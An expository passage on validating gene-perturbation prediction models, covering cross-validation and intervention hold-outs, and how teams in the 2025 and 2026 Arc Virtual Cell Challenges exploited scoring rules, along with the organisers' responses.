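A biologist who reserves a gene for testing can't use it for fitting. Huang and colleagues measured how much having fewer genes for fitting matters in the RPE1 cell line. In each of five splits, they kept 218 test genes fixed and fitted a simple model to growing shares of the other 871. For each test gene, they took the 100 genes that responded most strongly and counted how often the model predicted the right direction of change. They then subtracted the score of a baseline that always predicts the average response in the training data.

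| Genes used for fitting | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|
| 87 | 0.01 points |
| 218 | 1.33 points |
| 436 | 1.72 points |
| 653 | 2.08 points |
| 871 | 2.38 points |

Moving 218 of the 871 genes from fitting to testing would therefore reduce the gain by about 0.3 points. It would also double the test set, narrowing the confidence interval by about 30%. Scaled from the interval that Huang and colleagues report for all six splits, the half-width for one split would fall from roughly 1.5 points to 1.1. The move is worthwhile for someone who wants to show that the model beats the baseline. But a laboratory with only 218 genes for fitting would lose almost the whole gain if it moved 131 of them to testing.

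After the test, researchers can refit the model on all the interventions. This lets them use the held-out data, but the published score is then for the earlier model, and nobody has tested the final one.

### Cross-validation over interventions

In cross-validation, researchers rotate which interventions they hold out, as in the yeast experiment described earlier. If they divide the Adamson screen into five groups, they fit on about 69 perturbations in each round, and the combined score covers all 86 instead of 17.

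| Scheme | What the score estimates | How selection can leak in |
|---|---|---|
| One sealed set | The pass rate of the frozen model | Changing the model after the test and testing again |
| Cross-validation | The average performance of a fitting method | Reporting the best score among several settings |
| Nested cross-validation | The average performance of fitting and tuning together | Changing the procedure after seeing the outer score |

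Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other datasets of the same kind better than it estimates the error of the model in hand. Cross-validation is therefore more useful for choosing a fitting method than for deciding whether to rely on one particular model.

The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation are too narrow. Each case helps to fit some models and test another, so the errors in different rounds are correlated. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate.

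Ordinary cross-validation doesn't remove the bias from reporting the best of several scores. If 20 settings guess at random, independently of one another, on 86 yes-or-no interventions, the best score averages about 60%. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) selected settings by their cross-validation scores on random data with no real difference between the classes, and found that the winning setting's score was too optimistic. Nested cross-validation almost removed the bias in their tests.

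1. Divide the interventions into five outer groups and set one aside.
2. Run a separate cross-validation on the other four groups to choose the settings.
3. Refit the model on all four groups with those settings, and score it on the group set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer group and average the scores.

*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports similar results on random data. Scores rose above chance only when the validation method pooled training and test data. With nested cross-validation or a separate test set, they stayed at chance for every sample size.

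The outer rounds may choose different settings, so the nested score doesn't measure the performance of any single model. Leakage can also happen before the split, for example if the researcher uses the responses to all the interventions to choose which input variables to keep.

Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for a different procedure, which produces better confidence intervals and isn't meant for tuning.

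Panagopoulos and colleagues left every method at its default settings, which prevents leakage through tuning within their study. However, the methods' designers may have chosen those defaults using the same public screens.

### Predicting interventions that nobody has tried

Ordinary cross-validation assumes that past and future data come from the same distribution. Eigenmann, Mukherjee and Maathuis (2020), in *Evaluation of Causal Structure Learning Algorithms via Risk Estimation*, point out that a causal model describes many distributions, which may differ between interventions. A random split doesn't test the model on a new intervention, and no split can supply data from an intervention that nobody has carried out.

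To evaluate algorithms that learn causal graphs, Eigenmann and colleagues therefore leave out one whole intervention at a time. Suppose a biologist studying 100 genes has switched off 20 of them, one at a time. For each of the 20, the method compares two lists.

1. Run the algorithm on the unperturbed data and the other 19 interventions. List the genes that the resulting graph says the omitted gene affects, directly or indirectly.
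2. Compare the data from the omitted intervention with the unperturbed data, and list the genes whose activity changed significantly.
3. Divide the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one, and subtract the result from 1. This is the error.

If the graph predicts changes in B, C and D, and the experiment shows changes in B, C and E, the error is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The average over the 20 interventions estimates the error for the 80 genes that nobody has switched off. For the 20 that the biologist switched off, the algorithm can use all the data, so Eigenmann and colleagues calculate a second average without leaving anything out. They weight the two averages by the share of genes each represents. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.2, the overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44.

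To rank two algorithms correctly, the method relies on the assumption that their relative performance on the interventions already tried is representative of their relative performance on the rest. Eigenmann and colleagues say that this assumption can't be tested, and that it becomes stronger as the number of interventions falls.

In their simulations, which covered more than 40,000 settings, the method often ranked the algorithms correctly, and it did better with more interventions. But they chose the variables to intervene on at random, which makes the tested interventions representative on average. Biologists usually choose genes for particular reasons. One of the datasets that Huang and colleagues used covers only transcription factors, which regulate other genes, and another comes from a screen of genes that cells need to survive. Cross-validation within either dataset estimates how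 well a model predicts the effects of intervening on similar genes, but gives much weaker evidence about other genes.

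## What gene-perturbation competitions show about scoring

A held-out set can give misleading results if researchers can exploit the scoring rule, even when the set is large, new and properly withheld. The best-documented case is the first Virtual Cell Challenge, which the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, ran in 2025. Teams had to predict how human embryonic stem cells respond when an experimenter silences a gene.

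Arc silenced 300 genes with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) and measured about 300,000 cells. According to Arc Institute's *Behind the Data of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, CRISPRi sharply reduces the messenger RNA a gene produces but leaves its DNA intact, so the expression data also show how well the silencing worked. Teams received the results for 150 genes. Arc used another 50 for a live leaderboard and the last 100 for the final ranking. Turbine, a company that took part, reports this split in *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025). Another participant, lcmchris, puts the final set at 50 genes in *A little foray into the virtual cell challenge*, but the three sets would then add up to only 250.

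When the competition opened, Arc Institute announced that only the final set would decide the ranking, and that it would release this set one week before the deadline. Over 1,200 teams submitted predictions and over 300 made a final submission, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*.

The interventions were new for these cells, but other laboratories had already silenced most of the same genes in other cells. Chu, who took part in the contest, reports in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* that one public screen covered 47 of the 50 leaderboard genes.

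### Three measures and a cap

Arc scored each submission in three ways.

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between predicted and measured expression across about 18,000 genes.
- The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) measures whether a team's prediction for gene A is closer to the true effects of silencing A than to those of silencing other genes. It is 1 if A's true effects are the closest of all, and about 0.5 for a random guess.
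- The differential expression score (DES) compares lists of the genes whose expression changed significantly. It is the share of the true list that also appears on the predicted list. If the predicted list is too long, only the genes with the largest predicted changes count.

Arc then compared each result with a baseline that predicts the average training response for every gene. A team scored 0 on a measure if it did no better than the baseline and 1 if its predictions were perfect. Its overall score was the average of these three scores. According to lcmchris, the baseline had a DES of 0.106, a PDS of 0.514 and an MAE of 0.027.

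One of Chu's submissions had a DES of 0.239, a PDS of 0.519 and an MAE of 0.157. Its DES was 15% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score, (0.239 − 0.106)/(1 − 0.106), and its PDS was 1% of the way. Its MAE was nearly six times the baseline's, but counted as 0 rather than as a negative score. The average of the three is 5.3%, which matches the score Chu reports.

Raising the PDS by 0.1 added 6.9 points to the overall score, while raising the DES by 0.1 added 3.7, because the baseline PDS was closer to a perfect score. The team that came second noticed this and designed its model accordingly.

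The cap on MAE mattered more. The baseline is hard to beat on MAE because most genes barely respond, so predicting little change is nearly right for them. Teams that expected to score 0 on this measure had no reason to keep their errors small.

### Higher scores without better biology

Exaggerating a prediction could raise its PDS. Lapierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, gives an example with one measured gene. Silencing A raises the gene's expression by 1 unit, and silencing B raises it by 0.1. A correct prediction of 1 for A is 0.9 closer to A's effect than to B's. A prediction of 10 is badly wrong, but it is also 0.9 closer to A's effect, at 9 units from A's and 9.9 from B's. A cautious prediction of 0.55 is equally far from both.

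When thousands of genes are measured, exaggerating the predicted changes can improve the PDS. A prediction of very small changes is closest to the perturbation with the weakest effects, whichever perturbation the team was trying to predict. Once every predicted change is larger than the true ones, enlarging the predictions further adds the same amount to every distance, and the ranking depends only on whether the team predicted a rise or a fall for each gene. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, show that the PDS also depends heavily on the choice of distance metric.

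Scaling only exaggerates a signal, so a team still needs real information to predict which genes rise and fall. The DES was easier to exploit. Some teams submitted unperturbed control cells as raw counts but took the logarithm of 1 plus the count for perturbed cells. A gene with a count of 100 then appears to fall to 4.6, a 22-fold drop, while one with a count of 1 falls only to 0.69. Nearly every gene seems to have changed, and the most active genes seem to have changed most, so they fill the predicted list. These genes also appeared most often on the true lists, so the submission could score well without any information about which gene the experimenter had silenced.

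*Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that such transformations, applied to random data, sometimes scored higher than the best models. They also made the mean absolute error (MAE) much worse, but the cap removed the penalty.

Arc updated its software to reject submissions that mixed the two formats. Chu then got the same result another way, by setting the control cells close to zero and submitting the same average profile for every silenced gene.

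| Submission | DES | PDS | MAE | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.106 | 0.514 | 0.027 | 0 |
| Training gene with the most similar cell counts | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.036 | 5.8 |
| Most active genes marked as changed | 0.239 | 0.519 | 0.157 | 5.3 |
| One profile for every gene, controls near zero | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 10.2 |

Chu found the last method too late to try it on the leaderboard, so its DES of 0.32 comes from the training data. Lapierre split the cells for each perturbation into two halves and used one half to predict the other, which gave a DES of only about 0.39. So a prediction that ignored the intervention scored nearly as well as a repeat of the experiment. The comparison is rough because halving the number of cells makes the measurements noisier. Lapierre attributes the low split-half score to genes with almost no expression, where one or two stray molecules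 can make a change look significant.

The submission based on cell counts exploited leakage instead. Arc had told teams how many cells it measured for each perturbation and the typical number of RNA molecules per cell. Silencing an important gene can kill cells or slow their growth, so these figures are partly outcomes of the intervention. Chu used the figures to find the most similar training gene and copied its results. This mainly helped identify genes that had no effect when silenced.

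The overall score could also rank methods in a strange order. Chu's teammate Harlan Stevens matched leaderboard genes to training genes with similar names, such as ZNF108 and ZNF204, and scored 4.78. A method that used measured effects of the same genes in another cell line scored only 4.31. The half-point difference on 50 genes may be luck, and related genes sometimes have similar names, but one would expect the real measurements to score clearly higher.

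### Arc's response and the final results

Arc also corrected an error in the PDS calculation in early October, which lowered the score of Chu's cell-count submission from 9.4 to 5.8. It decided that changing the scoring rule during the competition would be unfair, so it added a second $100,000 award, the Generalist Prize. Arc took the 50 final entries with the highest ordinary scores, ranked them on seven measures, including the original three, and gave the prize to the entry with the best average rank. A poor MAE now hurt a team's average rank, but coming last instead of first on one measure could worsen that average by only seven places.

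| Award | Team | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| First, $100,000 | BM_xTVC, BioMap Research | A pretrained model combined with statistical features |
| Second, $50,000 | XLearning Lab, Sichuan University | A simple neural network that predicts average responses |
| Third, $25,000 | Outlier, from three universities | A statistical method that transfers effects between cell lines |
| Generalist, $100,000 | Altos Labs | A generative model of individual cells |

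According to Lapierre, the winner's MAE was over 37 times the baseline's, and was still the lowest in the top ten. Without the cap, the winner's MAE score would have been about −36, averaged with two other scores of at most 1 each, and all of the top 50 would have had negative overall scores.

The winning models may still have captured some biology. Arc Institute argues that teams needed real signal to do well on the DES, and Turbine defends the three measures as a reasonable first attempt. But the ranking measured performance on a task that tolerated enormous errors in predicted expression. Arc concluded that models did not yet consistently outperform simple baselines across all the measures.

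Arc's summary does not compare the winners' final scores with their leaderboard scores. Turbine's regression model led the leaderboard for a while and finished 15th, but other teams kept improving their submissions in the meantime, so its drop in rank is weak evidence of overfitting.

### Why sealing the data did not help

Arc's final set protected well against teams that had adapted to the 50 leaderboard genes. It could not protect against teams that exploited the scoring rule, because they could do so without any held-out scores. Team Outlier scaled its predictions to improve the PDS and chose the scaling factors by cross-validation on the training data. Chu also tested the near-zero controls on the training data. Both methods exploit the scoring rule, so they work on any set scored by the same rule.

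| | Overfitting to held-out outcomes | Exploiting the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher learns | Which outcomes this set contains | How the software turns predictions into scores |
| Where they can learn it | Held-out scores | Training data and public code |
| New interventions, same rule | The advantage disappears | The advantage remains |
| Same interventions, better rule | The advantage may remain | The advantage disappears |
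| Useful defence | Sealed data or limited feedback | Attempts to break the rule before the test |

Controlled reuse of the held-out data wouldn't have helped either. Thresholdout compares development and held-out scores, and a scoring trick that works equally well on both leaves no gap to detect. A researcher could even preregister the trick, freeze it and pass a test on data that nobody had opened before.

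An organiser can look for such problems by submitting predictions that contain no information about the intervention, such as the same profile for every gene, and transforming them in every way the software allows. If any of these predictions scores well, the scoring rule needs to change. Arc could have done this with its 150 training genes, without any held-out data. If Arc had supplied the control cells itself instead of letting teams submit their own, it would also have blocked the DES tricks that relied on altered controls.

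### When copies count as evidence

A scoring flaw can affect the results even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Panagopoulos and colleagues found that the winner on their precision measure usually changed with the number of genes counted, and they traced part of the problem to a routine step in Arc's evaluation software.

Many models predict one average profile for each perturbation, but the software requires a group of cells, so researchers copy the profile once for each real cell. The software then uses the Mann–Whitney test to identify which genes changed. This test compares every predicted cell with every control cell and counts how often the predicted one has higher expression.

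Suppose we compare a single predicted profile with 100 control cells, and the predicted expression of some gene is higher than in 70 of them. If the gene had not changed, we would expect a count of 50, with a standard deviation of about 29. A count of 70 is 0.69 standard deviations above that, which is unremarkable (p = 0.49).

With 100 copies of the profile, the count is 7,000 and the expected value is 5,000. The test treats the copies as independent cells, so it uses a standard deviation of only about 383. This puts the same prediction 5.2 standard deviations above the expected value, with a p-value of about 2 in 10 million. Copying has multiplied the test statistic by 7.6 without adding any information, which is pseudoreplication again, this time in the predictions instead of the measurements. The test's correction for tied values makes the statistic slightly larger, because it lowers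 the standard deviation from about 409 to 383.

Across 621 million combinations of a perturbation and a gene, the software marked 67% of the predicted changes as significant. It marked 69% as significant for a baseline that always predicts the average control profile, and so predicts no change. This is probably because many genes are inactive in most cells, so their average expression across the control cells is higher than their expression in a typical control cell.

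The effect on rankings depends on how many genes a metric counts. Panagopoulos and colleagues also used a measure called overlap, which limits the list to the number of genes that really changed. When both measures counted 50 genes, precision and overlap ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. At 4,000 genes the correlation was 0.03, because precision still included genes that only copying had made significant.

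The 2025 winner also repeated its outputs to meet the requirements of the DES. The DES limits the length of the predicted list, which should reduce the harm from this repetition, but nobody seems to have measured how much the repetition affected the final ranking.

### Whether deep models beat simple baselines

Choices about scoring have also shaped the field's main dispute. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared five foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) and two other deep models against deliberately simple methods. None of the deep models outperformed the simple methods, and for perturbations absent from the training data, they did no better than predicting the average training response.

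A very simple baseline, the average response across perturbations, can win because most perturbations cause some of the same changes, such as a general stress response. The average captures little beyond these shared changes, but it still scores well on a metric that weights every gene equally. Later researchers therefore proposed metrics that focus on what is specific to each perturbation. One approach, which Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, measures effects relative to the average perturbed cell instead of the control cells. Another, by Mejia and colleagues, gives more weight to the genes that each perturbation changes. With these weights, the average response scores badly, and better predictors beat it.

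Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, tested this on the responses of one human cell line to 14,026 drug compounds. They held out whole families of compounds with the same core structure. Their first metric used the same gene weights for every compound, with lower weights for genes whose expression varied a lot. The second, the official metric of a prediction contest, gave more weight to the genes that each compound changed.

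| Model | Error, first metric | Rank | Error, contest metric | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model of chemical fingerprints | 0.1100 | 1 | 0.5126 | 5 |
| Deep network | 0.1113 | 2 | 0.4977 | 1 |
| Deep network with data on similar compounds | 0.1123 | 3 | 0.5008 | 2 |
| Linear model of chemical descriptors | 0.1128 | 4 | 0.5109 | 4 |
| Average training response | 0.1155 | 5 | 0.5390 | 6 |
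| Average of the most similar compounds | 0.1166 | 6 | 0.5105 | 3 |

Bisht and Agarwal would have concluded from the first metric that a simple linear model performs best. The deep networks win on the second metric, although the best one's error is only 3% lower than the linear model's. The second metric is the better choice for someone who wants to know what a drug changes, but it barely penalizes a model for wrongly predicting changes in unaffected genes.

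Panagopoulos and colleagues found that the best method overall was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used a database of known gene functions. It identified 7.2% of the most affected genes, compared with 6.7% for the average training response and 6.3% for a deep network called GEARS. The linear model from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' study did worse than the average training response. Panagopoulos and colleagues suggest that the earlier study favoured this model partly by scoring the 1,000 most active genes instead of the genes that changed.

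Newer deep models may have moved further ahead. Google's *CellGemma* reports that its open model, trained on more than 564 million cell states, captures nearly 50% more biological signal than a simple statistical average. That figure covers drugs and immune signals as well as gene perturbations, so it doesn't settle the dispute about genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' older finding still holds for the models and metrics they used, but it is no longer a safe summary of deep learning in general.

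### The 2026 challenge

Arc changed both the task and the scoring for its second competition (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). It supplied no training set. Teams received unperturbed cells from six cell lines and a list of genes, and had to predict what would happen when Arc silenced those genes. Arc used three of the lines for the live leaderboard and kept the other three for the final ranking. It also replaced the original three measures with six, because it had concluded that a narrow scoring rule encourages teams to optimise for the metric instead of modelling the biology.

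Arc announced the results in November 2026. The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the next five teams all scored within 0.02 of FlowState. These figures come from *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技 that also relays Arc's analysis.

The new task used unfamiliar cells, but nearly all of its genes had already been perturbed in other cell lines. Of the 300 test genes, 277 were in public data from one widely used cell line, and 298 were in data from two others. The leading teams started from these measured responses and adjusted them for the new cells. Illumina could also draw on its own atlas of perturbations in more than 200 cell lines, while FlowState, which had no laboratory of its own, combined 222 datasets from 128 studies. Illumina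 (2026) describes the test cells as unseen, but the rules allowed private data, so outsiders have to rely on each team's account of what its data contained.

The 2026 results, unlike those from 2025, allow a comparison of leaderboard and final scores. Across 638 teams, the two were strongly correlated, so the leaderboard was a good guide to which teams were strong. It was less reliable among the top 20, where FlowState rose from fifth to second and X-team, from the drug company Xaira, fell from second to third. Teams with such similar scores can easily change places. The leaderboard and final test sets also used different cell lines, so the comparison can't separate overfitting from a change in difficulty, which it could do with a random Kaggle split.

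The scores still partly reflected choices that had little to do with predicting biology. Teams first predicted average changes and then generated individual cells to match. According to DeepTech深科技, changing only how a team generated the cells could shift its score by 0.004, while third and fourth place were about 0.002 apart. A shift of that size could not have erased Illumina's lead of 0.105.

The wider set of measures also did not stop a model with an obvious flaw from winning. Silencing a gene typically changed the expression of 22 to 44 other genes in the leaderboard cells, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500 changes, and X-team's predicted between 122 and 136.

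The ten best models on the leaderboard predicted responses that were too alike across the new cell lines. For the same silenced gene, their predictions for different lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the responses Arc measured had a similarity of 0.55. The models had mostly learned what cell lines have in common, which the existing data already showed, and much less about how they differ. They did worst on the brain tumour line U-87MG, where silencing a gene typically changed 102 others, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two final lines. With only three lines in the final set, one unusual line can have a large effect on the result.

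David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current models add little to what real measurements in another cell line would reveal. This suggests comparing models in any test of this kind with a baseline that ignores whatever is new in the test. In 2025, that meant predicting the same response for every gene. In 2026, it meant copying each gene's measured response from another cell line, and a model's lead over that baseline measures how much it has learned about the new cells.
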